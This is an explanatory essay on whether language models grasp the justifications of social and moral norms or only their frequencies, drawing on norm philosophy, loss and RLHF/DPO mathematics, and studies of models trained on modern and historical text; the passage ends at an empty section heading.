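# Do Language Models Learn the Reasons Behind Human Norms, or Only What Most People Say and Do?

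## What a norm is, and what it means to grasp its justification

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about manners, money, quarrels and medical choices, and the answers reflect norms about what a guest owes a host, when a lie is excusable, or how much one may ask of a friend. The models learned these norms from people, but it is unclear whether they learned only which verdicts are common or also, for some norms at least, the considerations that make a verdict right, which they could then apply to cases their training never covered. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart in everyday matters, where most common verdicts are also defensible. They lead to different answers when the circumstances are odd or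 the majority is wrong.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. It can then continue a sermon or a hostile online argument about equally well. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on preference feedback, which consists of judgments by people or other models about which of two answers is better. Norms influence the model at both stages, first through what people wrote and then through what the judges preferred.

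### Norms, descriptive norms and conventions

A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which the members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Norms vary in seriousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists the ban on theft alongside rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, add that norms hold independently of any law or institution, and that people comply with them as ends in themselves, not only for what they stand to gain. Some of their best evidence comes from experimental economics. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 people play a game in anonymous groups of four. Each player decided how much money to put into a common project, and could also pay one unit to take three units away from another player, such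 as one who had contributed little. The groups changed after every round, so punishing brought the punisher no benefit. Even so, 84.3% of the players punished at least once in six rounds.

A person can be committed to a norm in this way, following it faithfully and accepting a personal loss to enforce it, without knowing what it is for.

Psychologists also distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what most people in a group do, from an injunctive norm, which is what most of them approve of. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, imagines a society in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, yet bribery is widespread. An observer who counted what people do there could reach the opposite conclusion from one who counted their opinions. A norm also doesn't always show up in what people do. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's report that the Ik, a starving group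 of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and hunted alone and in secret to escape the duty to share. A norm of reciprocity explains this behaviour, but an observer who only counted acts of reciprocity would have concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

For this reason Bicchieri defines social norms by expectations and preferences. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to, perhaps with sanctions if they don't. Bicchieri's "descriptive norms", such as fashions, require only the first belief. Psychologists use the term more broadly, for whatever most people do. Most people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, which makes coat-wearing a descriptive norm in the broader sense, but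 they would wear them whatever their neighbours did, so Bicchieri classes it as a shared habit.

A convention is a norm that each person has reason to follow mainly because the others do. Driving on the right is the stock example. The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out in full. Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when:

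- everyone conforms to it and expects everyone else to;
- everyone has about the same preferences among the possible outcomes;
- everyone wants general conformity, provided that nearly all the others conform;
- some incompatible regularity would have served, had people settled on that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing so much. He imagined an isolated people who believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language is still conventional. If Burge is right, people can follow a convention perfectly while being wrong about what makes it worth following.

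### What justifies a norm

The justification of a norm is the consideration that makes following it right or sensible. It differs from the norm's historical cause and from the reasons people usually cite. Suppose a village forbids drinking from a certain well. The ban began two centuries ago because a landowner wanted the water for his cattle, and parents tell their children that a ghost lives in the well. The water also contains arsenic. Only the arsenic justifies the ban, although nobody in the village knows about it and it played no part in the ban's history. If a filter removed the arsenic, the ban would lose its justification, but its origin and the reason parents give for it would stay the same.

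Some norms have no justification to grasp. Bicchieri describes norms that nearly everyone follows, though most people privately dislike them, because each person mistakenly assumes that the others follow them out of conviction. This mistake can explain how such a norm survives, but it doesn't justify the norm.

The justification for a pure convention is how other people behave. Suppose that a share *p* of oncoming drivers keep to the right. A driver who also keeps right passes the next car safely with probability *p*, and one who keeps left does so with probability 1 − *p*, so keeping right is the better choice exactly when *p* is greater than one half. A learner who merely counts drivers and joins the majority will drive on the same side as one who understands collisions. Frequency tracking (judging or acting according to how common a verdict or behaviour is in the data) therefore coincides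 here with reason tracking (judging or acting according to whether the norm's justification applies in the case at hand). In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) makes a similar point that only evidence from other people can support the belief that one should wear a business suit to a meeting.

Even for conventions, though, a learner has to count the relevant population. A learner whose data describe mostly American drivers will find that a large majority drive on the right, but people in Leeds drive on the left.

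The dispute about language models concerns norms whose justification does not depend on how many people follow them. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) argues that under normal conditions, other people's conformity is not a good reason to obey a moral norm; the reason must lie in the norm itself. Bicchieri illustrates this with excuses. Someone who has not paid their dues can reasonably plead that nobody pays, but a soldier who has murdered prisoners cannot plead that the whole unit did it. Bicchieri grants that moral commitments give way where killing is routine, citing the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers. This evidence shows how people come to behave, but it does not justify the killing.

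Many norms fall in between. Bicchieri thinks that norms of fairness keep their value only while most people observe them, though they also serve a purpose that people can state and defend. Even when wide observance is no part of a norm's justification, it can be evidence that the norm is justified. A new employee who copies the way older colleagues handle complaints is probably doing something sensible, but those colleagues may all be copying a few early employees who knew no better. So a reason tracker can also consult the majority, as long as it treats the majority's view as evidence, which better evidence can outweigh.

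Olson concludes from this that if a system takes its norms entirely from data, any true moral belief it holds is a matter of "epistemic luck", because bad data would just as easily have given it the opposite belief. The proposed check is to retrain the system on the same cases with the verdicts reversed. Its views on conventions should reverse, but its moral views should not change. Olson's remedy is to build in moral first principles, though Olson concedes that these also come from people, which seems a strong objection. Children also get their morals from other people, and nobody concludes from this alone that children never understand them. It is more informative to ask what a learner can do with a norm once it has learned it.

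### Five marks of grasp

A working test of whether a learner grasps a norm's justification has five marks:

1. The learner makes exceptions where the justification lapses.
2. It extends the norm to new cases that the justification covers.
3. It ignores details that have no bearing on the justification.
4. It can find a majority mistaken.
5. It acts on the reason it states.

Much of the justification for the rule against cutting in line is that people who have waited should not have to wait longer just because someone else doesn't want to wait. Standing in line is itself a convention, and numbered tickets would work as well. A frequency tracker is a learner that judges a case by how often people condemn similar conduct, while a reason tracker judges it by whether someone who has waited is made worse off.

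| Incident | Frequency tracker | Reason tracker |
|---|---|---|
| A man walks past the line to drop a finished form into a box beside the counter. | Wrong: he went ahead of the line. | Fine: nobody waits longer. |
| An office has a sign-in sheet and no line. A late arrival writes her name in the blank space above the first one. | No objection: hardly anyone has ever condemned this. | Wrong: everybody on the sheet drops a place. |
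| A customer cuts in front of six people. In one account he wears a suit, in another overalls. | Harsher on whichever man people more often blame. | The same verdict on both. |
| At one station nearly everyone shoves ahead and nearly everyone approves. Frail passengers keep missing the last train. | Acceptable at this station. | Unfair to the passengers left behind. |
| Both learners state that whoever has waited longest goes first. The woman at the back has waited longest, because the clerk sent her away from the front to fetch a document. | She stays at the back. | She goes first. |

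This works only if the incidents are unusual. Everybody knows that a person having a heart attack may go to the front of the line, so a learner could get that exception right by counting how often people say so. With enough stories about form boxes in its data, the frequency tracker would get the form box right too. The marks are therefore the strongest evidence in cases that few people have ever judged. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a learner might grasp the justification perfectly but miss the fact about the clerk.

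The station is the least clear-cut of the five. A passenger who is alone in waiting her turn there may achieve nothing except missing her train, so the reason tracker's verdict is about the practice, not advice to her to wait. A learner can grasp the justification for a good rule and still be unsure whether a given person should follow it when everyone else ignores it.

Psychologists have asked children whether an act would be all right if an authority allowed it, and have asked adults and language models when someone may break a rule. Acting on the stated reason is the hardest sign of understanding to check, because a fluent speaker can give a decent reason for almost any verdict after the fact.

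### Hills, Hart and Sellars

The emphasis on new cases comes mostly from the philosopher Alison Hills. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) describes understanding why something is right or wrong as having a set of six abilities. Suppose the claim is that plagiarism is wrong, and the reason is that it is a form of stealing. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of the claim, explain it in their own words, infer the claim from the reason, and give the reason when presented with the claim. They can also do the last two in a similar but not identical case, such as a composer who copies another composer's melody.

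In the plagiarism example from Croce's *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2019), Emily, an established ethicist, tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is stealing. Peter now knows why it is wrong, but on Hills's view he does not yet understand why, since he may only be able to repeat the reason. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, finds this conception too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. For Sliwa, Emily and Peter are in the same kind of mental state, but Emily knows more and can, for example, tell plagiarism from copyright infringement. Peter would catch up with her if he were told enough.

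Croce doubts that hearing more reasons is enough to grasp a justification. Emily might give Peter every relevant reason, and he might believe each one and still have no idea how any of them bears on the conclusion. That seems right, and it matters for a learner that has absorbed millions of written explanations, because we can conclude little from their number without checking whether the learner can use them.

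In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished people who accept a rule from those who only watch others follow it. Someone who only watches traffic can treat a red light as a sign that cars will stop. Drivers who accept the rule treat the light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who does not. Hart called this the internal point of view. A model in pretraining has a task much like the watcher's, since it only has to predict what people will write. However, accepting a rule in Hart's sense does not require grasping its justification, since he allowed that people may accept rules out of unreflecting tradition or a wish to do as others do.

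In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars raised a puzzle about learning. If obeying a rule means having the rule in mind and acting so as to satisfy it, then nobody could learn a first language by obeying its rules, because they would already need a language in which to think of them. Sellars's solution was a category between obeying a rule and matching it by accident, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. A honeybee's turns and wiggles, for example, occur because they belong to a dance that evolution has preserved, though the bee has no conception of the dance. Sellars thought children's early speech is similar, because training shapes it to fit the rules before the child can think of any rule. Training a model on feedback looks much like this.

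The three accounts differ on whether behaviour alone could show that a learner has got further. Leiter (2022) reads Hart as a behaviourist in the manner of Gilbert Ryle, who treated states of mind largely as dispositions to behave, and holds that later commentators have misunderstood Hart on this. If accepting a rule just consists in dispositions to comply, to criticise and to demand compliance, then enough behaviour in enough situations settles whether someone accepts it. Hills's abilities also show themselves in performance, but Hills adds a requirement about motive, which a single performance cannot establish. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, though not for the reason that makes it right, and the customer sees no difference. Sellars's distinction depends on why the behaviour occurs. A bee and a person who has learned the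 steps could trace the same figure, so distinguishing the two cases requires some knowledge of what produced it.

Well-chosen situations can narrow the gap. Bicchieri considers people who cooperate in a one-off game, where benevolence and a norm of cooperation lead to the same move. A second game can separate these motives. In it, the other player has to choose the opposite of whatever the subject chooses, so the subject must either exploit or be exploited. If the loss is not too large, a benevolent person should prefer to be exploited, while someone who was only following the norm has no reason to. The five marks work in the same way, by looking for cases in which counting and reasoning lead to different answers. A learner with a vast stock of patterns could still pass every case anyone thought to try and fail the next one, so behaviour alone cannot fully settle the question Sellars raised.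 However, researchers can test a language model in ways that nobody can test a shopkeeper. They can train two copies on different data and compare them, or alter a model's internal states while it answers and see whether the verdict changes.

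## How training on text passes on the norms of its writers

In pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the model so that the token the writer actually used becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

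Here *T* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is in nats. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.693 nats if the probability was one half, and 4.6 nats if it was 1%.

The formula makes no mention of norms. They enter because writers pass judgment on what people do, and the model has to predict a verdict like any other piece of text. Suppose that many passages in a corpus describe someone reading a friend's diary without asking, and that each passage continues with either "wrong" or "fine". Let *q* be the share of passages that continue with "wrong", and *p* the probability that the model gives to that word. The average cost per passage is

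−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]. It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 70% of the passages condemn the act, a model that predicts 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 nats. A model that predicts 0.9 has a slightly lower loss on the passages that condemn the act but a much higher loss on the others, for an average of 0.765. Even a prediction of 0.5 would give a lower average, 0.693. The result also holds for a choice among thousands of tokens, because the average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*), which is zero only when every predicted probability equals the true share.

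Pretraining by itself therefore rewards matching the shares in the corpus and penalises exaggerating the majority. A loss that counted correct guesses would instead favour always giving the majority answer, because a model that always guessed "wrong" would be right 70% of the time, while one that guessed "wrong" seven times in ten would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Under the actual loss, a well-trained model that draws tokens at random from its probabilities will condemn the diary reader about seven times in ten. Researchers who study social learning call this pattern linear copying. Post-training often raises the majority's share further.

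Real models only approach the minimum loss, and they have no single share to match, because the probability of each next word depends on everything earlier in the passage. The same model can give "wrong" a 95% probability after the opening of a sermon and a 40% probability after the opening of a gossip column.

### Whose norms the text carries

A model that matched its corpus perfectly could still be mistaken about people, because a corpus samples writing rather than people. Someone who posts every day has more than a hundred times the weight of someone who posts twice a year, and people who never write have none. If a corpus holds ten times as much English as Polish, and the model applies what it learns in one language to the other, English-speaking writers will strongly influence even its Polish answers.

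In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a skew of this kind. They gave 11 models 400 rules of thumb about everyday conduct, taken from sources such as advice columns and Reddit, and had each model estimate how many people would agree with each rule. They then compared the estimates with those of 100 American annotators. All 11 models came closest to annotators who were under 40, had never married and had no children. Eight came closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000. Some of these groups must have been very small. The models had also gone through post-training, so the text may not be the only source of the skew.

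Writers also choose what to write about. People tell stories about the man who pushed to the front of the line, but hardly anyone describes an orderly one. Writers are selective about reactions too, because a shouting match on a bus makes a better story than passengers looking out of the window.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much restraint a model would have to learn about. The researchers built a dataset called NormReact from 450 short accounts of norm violations, such as a coworker taking credit for someone else's work. They asked 871 Americans how the violator would feel, and what relatives and close friends, looser acquaintances, and strangers would and should do about the violation. The raters expected strangers to do nothing about 60% of the time and to confront the violator about 8% of the time. They expected relatives and close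 friends to do nothing 22% of the time and to confront the violator 35% of the time.

Six models, among them GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted punishment in many cases where people expected none. They predicted gossip and telling people off especially often, and their predictions became less reliable as the observer became more distant from the violator. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards open confrontation, while the human raters still preferred restraint.

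Even a model that had learned its corpus perfectly could make this error. Suppose that 100 strangers each see someone break a norm and, as the raters expect, 60 do nothing and 8 confront the offender. If people write about half of the confrontations but only one in thirty of the cases where the stranger did nothing, the text will contain four confrontations and two cases of doing nothing. A model that matches the text will treat confronting the offender as twice as common as doing nothing, although doing nothing was more than seven times as common in life.

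The reporting rates in this example are invented, and nobody has shown that the real error arises this way. Rai and colleagues suggest that corpora contain too much outrage relative to everyday restraint, but also that post-training may reward decisive answers or push models towards open condemnation. They tested only post-trained models, so their results cannot separate these causes. They also compared the models with people's expectations, and people tend to overestimate how often others enforce norms. If the raters did so here, the models are even further from actual behaviour than from the raters' expectations.

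### Predicting the average verdict

Despite these skews, models are very good at estimating what Americans on average find acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. By coincidence, there were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated the average rating for each scenario, and the researchers measured how far each model and each participant was from the group average.

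| Model | Average error, in scale points | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The rounded figures are fairer, since participants could answer only in whole numbers. But the comparison still favors the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own ratings. A woman who sees nothing wrong with kissing at the movies counts as inaccurate, even if she knows that others disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared standard. That is plausible for belching at a job interview, but it would have been better to ask some participants to guess the average too. The researchers also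 credit the result to statistical learning from text alone, although all four models had gone through post-training.

The errors show more about how the models reach their estimates. When one model rated a scenario too high or too low, the others tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). People rated reading in church about 6.5 on average, but GPT-4.5 put it at 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models were too lenient about kissing at the movies. This may be another case of text differing from life, since novels and films are full of couples kissing in cinemas but seldom describe the annoyance of the people sitting behind them.

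The most interesting error for whether models learn the reasons behind norms concerns mumbling at the movies. Participants rated it 4.00 on average, while the four models' estimates ran from about 1.0 to 1.9. People keep quiet in a cinema so that others can hear the film, and someone who has to speak disturbs them least by speaking quietly. The models seem to have applied the generally bad reputation of mumbling to a setting where the reason for the norm favors it. A model that had learned only what people usually say about mumbling would make the same mistake. But this is only one scenario, and the participants didn't rate mumbling at the movies highly either.

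The high overall accuracy is compatible with both hypotheses. Since most people's verdicts on shouting in church follow from the disturbance it causes, a learner can predict the average either by recalling how often people condemn such things or by working out how much disturbance there would be. Few people have written about doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, but a learner could still predict the verdict fairly well by combining how strict people are about elevators with how odd they find jigsaw puzzles in public, without knowing why either matters. The models also had to predict what a group of people would say. Even a perfect reason tracker should do that by thinking about the group, so a good answer doesn't show how the model would judge the case for itself.

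### Models trained on old text

If models get their norms from the corpus, training on a different corpus should give them different norms. Several groups have tested this, partly by accident, by training models only on old documents. They usually hoped to help historians or to see whether a model can anticipate later discoveries. The largest such model in English is talkie-1930, trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents, court decisions and other texts from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). TypewriterLM has about half as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three much smaller models trained on Polish print from 1800 to 1918. When asked when the Berlin Wall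 fell, the largest of the three answered 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

The clearest examples of moral verdicts come from *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which turned 12 questions from old Gallup polls and from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, into unfinished sentences. Each sentence called for a one-word judgment and then a reason. Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", on the ground that no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime. It gave the same verdict on spanking a misbehaving child, "because it prevents him from doing worse". It called marriage between a man and a woman of different races "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Talkie and GPT-5.5, a current model at the time, took opposite sides on 10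 of the 12 questions.

Yakura and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question and chose one to represent the model. On spanking and euthanasia, talkie gave answers on both sides, so "justifiable" is only one of its verdicts on spanking. A model that has learned how common each view was in its training text should vary its answers like this when the writers of that text disagreed.

The historical models roughly approximate Olson's check, which is to retrain a system on reversed verdicts, and talkie's moral views did change with the corpus. Talkie also supports its verdict on interracial marriage with a claim about harmony, which would be a reason against a marriage if it were true. But where there was disharmony, much of it came from the hostility of neighbours and relatives, which the norm itself produced. Whatever talkie learned about how writers defended this norm, it did not identify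 the defence as a bad one.

This comparison has several limitations. Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, and for the General Social Survey they looked for items on which opinion had moved a lot, so the 10 disagreements out of 12 are weak evidence of how far the models differ on ordinary matters. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so the researchers had to restrict it to two options. The two models also differ in size, style and post-training, not only in the age of their text.

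Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of talkie, trained on web text with the same architecture and amount of computation, which would allow a closer comparison. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both models on questions whose answers came from texts of 1831 to 1930. On fill-in-the-blank questions, talkie gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the alternatives 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its twin. On questions that asked for a short passage from a particular kind of writer, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. So the corpus makes a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. But some of the wrong answers were recognizable by their modern phrasing, and few of the questions asked for a moral verdict. Putting the 12 moral questions to both models would be a much better test of whether old text alone produces the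 old verdicts.

Some later documents slipped through the filters on Talkie's training text, so the model can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some facts about the United Nations. To turn it into a chat partner, Levine and colleagues used examples from etiquette books and letter-writing manuals, which teach the norms of their time directly, but they also had modern Claude models score its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting each training answer to words from the old passage it was based on and a short list of function words. This keeps out modern vocabulary, but the questions could still introduce a modern selection of topics.

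We also can't use these models to find out what most people of the time believed. On the eight questions that came from Gallup, talkie agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll five times, about what you would expect from chance. The polls date from 1936 or later, so opinion may have changed after the model's training texts were written. But Yakura and colleagues point out that the surviving books and newspapers also come mainly from people who could write and find a publisher, and whose work ended up in a library. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and a single institution digitised four fifths of the Polish text.

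How prejudiced the Polish models appear depends heavily on the opening they are given. Kocur gave them "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period, and the middle-sized model continued with a stock figure of hostile journalism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. With openings that named no group, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in about 12% of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of these mentions and judged 3 prejudiced, too few to estimate a rate reliably. A headline about "the Jewish question" indicated what kind of article would follow, and training to predict the next token teaches a model to use such signs. A model can therefore learn a prejudice well but rarely show it without an opening that prompts it. The same general pattern holds outside Europe. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns users that the Classical Chinese model it describes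 reproduces its sources' views of women, other peoples and social rank.

### The arguments in the text

The best reason to think pretraining can teach more than frequencies is that text also contains arguments and circumstances, and a model that ignores them predicts badly. In the diary example, suppose that in three quarters of the passages the person who opens the diary is merely curious, and writers condemn the act 90% of the time. In the remaining quarter, the friend has gone missing and the diary may say where she went, and writers condemn the act only 10% of the time. The overall share of condemnation is still 70%. A model that uses only this share has an average loss of 0.611 nats per passage, while a model that distinguishes the two situations has an average loss of 0.325, a reduction of nearly half.

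Training rewards a model for matching the share of writers who give each verdict, so it also rewards learning what those shares depend on. Where verdicts depend on a norm's justification, the model can lower its loss by detecting whether that justification applies. Learning one general consideration, such as whether a friend would want their diary opened, may even take less of the model's capacity than storing separate shares for thousands of kinds of snooping. On this view, tracking reasons may be the most efficient way to track frequencies, so the two do not compete during training.

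Some evidence suggests that models form general moral categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could tell from a model's internal states which broad moral concern, such as harm or fairness, a text raised. The same review describes these categories as brittle. Models' answers endorse a principle in the abstract but contradict it in particular cases, and their justifications vary with cues about the person asking. Even when researchers can detect a category in a model's internal states, it may have little influence on the model's verdicts.

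I think the reply shows that pretraining can teach reasons, but it rewards a model for learning whatever reasons moved the writers, good or bad. If writers in the corpus are more forgiving of men who read other people's diaries than of women who do, a model lowers its loss by reproducing that difference. If most writers were unpersuaded by a sound argument, a model predicts their text best by treating the argument as weak. It can still learn the argument from the few who made it, and reproduce it when continuing one of their essays.

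Talkie seems to have learned its writers' inconsistencies in this way. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked with it and often asked about the rights of women, racial minorities and immigrants. Many objected that talkie endorsed equality in general but not in its judgments about particular groups. Many people writing before 1931 did the same, so a model that applied the principle consistently would have predicted their writing less well. A pretrained model's verdict therefore depends partly on whether the question is worded more like the writing of equality's defenders or of its opponents. Developers try to give the model a more stable voice in post-training, largely through preference feedback.

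## How preference feedback merges many judgments into one standard

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the next-token loss to example answers. In the classic form of the feedback stage that follows, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between pairs of the model's answers, and developers use many thousands of these choices to train the model further. Raters disagree about what makes an answer better, but each answer ends up with a single score. How much each view counts therefore depends on how developers calculate scores from the choices and use them to train the model.

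### From comparisons to behaviour

The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output one number, *r*, for each answer. Developers fit it to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it is one half. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

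*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this formula assumes all raters share one underlying set of preferences. On that assumption, a 60/40 split means A is slightly better and raters often make mistakes. The same split could come from 60 people who firmly hold one view and 40 who hold the other just as firmly.

Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, but they penalise it for moving away from its starting point, since a model that chases the score freely can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The quantity to maximise is

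average *r* − *β* × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π stands for the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers, and π₀ for the probabilities it gave before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the model moves away. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

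π*(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(*r*(answer)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut meant to reach the same solution without a separate reward model. It trains the language model itself to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

For two answers, the solution says that the new odds equal the starting odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/*β*. Some worked cases:

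| Starting share of A | Raters who prefer A | *β* | Final share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 70% | 60% | 1 | 78% |
| 30% | 60% | 1 | 39% |

Only the top row shows linear copying, in which the model reproduces the raters' shares. This requires a starting model that gives the answers equal probability and a *β* of exactly 1. When *β* is 0.1, a common setting for DPO, an answer preferred by a modest majority gets almost all the probability.

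The 70% row matches the earlier diary example, in which the model condemned the snooper 70% of the time after pretraining. If 60% of raters also prefer condemnation, the odds from the two groups multiply, and the trained model condemns the snooper 78% of the time, more than the share of either writers or raters who do. In the bottom row, the starting model leans the other way, and the answer most raters prefer remains the less likely one even after training.

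Real training runs stop before they reach this solution, and raters' preference for familiar-sounding text can give common answers a further advantage. The formula shows which way training pushes the model and how strongly.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

A rater's choice can depend on things missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that if every pair of answers comes up equally often, and the reward model can give any answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another answer from the set. With more than two answers and more than one kind of rater, this ranking can differ from majority rule.

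*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their actual win rates. At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all its opponents, must equal its actual win rate. If the two differed, raising or lowering the answer's score a little would improve the fit. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answers with higher scores are also the ones with higher actual win rates.

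Suppose a friend asks whether her wedding speech was good, when it dragged. Answer A calls it lovely. Answer B praises the opening and admits that the speech ran long. Answer C calls it dull. Of the raters, 55% care most about kindness and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 45% care most about honesty and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
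|---|---|---|
| A (lovely) | 55% against B, 55% against C | 0.55 |
| B (tactful) | 45% against A, 100% against C | 0.725 |
| C (dull) | 45% against A, 0% against B | 0.225 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.53 above A, so the reward model predicts that B beats A in 63% of comparisons, but the actual figure is 45%. If the model starts out giving each answer equally often, after training it gives B 55% of the time at *β* = 1 and more than 99% of the time at *β* = 0.1.

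Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours breadth of acceptance over depth of support, and they repeat the classic complaint that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The procedure did not select B for being both kind and honest, though many people would call it the right answer for that reason. If the starting model had never written the blunt answer C, the raters would have compared only A and B, and the white lie, A, would have won by 55 to 45. The kindness group could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 0.45. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport in this way.

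Routine data cleaning would also change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, treating the minority's choices as noise. With this step, A beats both rivals outright. The same raters with the same opinions can therefore produce a model that tells white lies or one that does not, depending on a processing step that nobody chose for its effect on honesty.

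Neither procedure accounts for how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total, and the information causes each of them one unit of annoyance but gives each poorer student 20 units of benefit. Mentioning the grant then has an average net benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out. If the model mentioned the grant half the time before training, it would mention it 20% of the time afterwards at *β* = 1 and about once in a million answers at *β* = 0.1.

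Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. A population in which nobody cares and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce 50/50 results. Asking each rater for more than one comparison, or recording how long they take to decide, can supply some of the missing information. But giving intense preferences more weight is risky because it can also give fanatics more influence.

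Preference feedback merges judgments only across differences that the reward model cannot detect. If an applicant writes that her parents cannot pay, raters can favour a paragraph about grants in her case but not in others, and a reward model can learn to score that paragraph differently in the two cases. Preference feedback can therefore teach a model to respond to circumstances that bear on a norm's justification, provided they appear in the text and raters respond to them.

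### What a comparison leaves out

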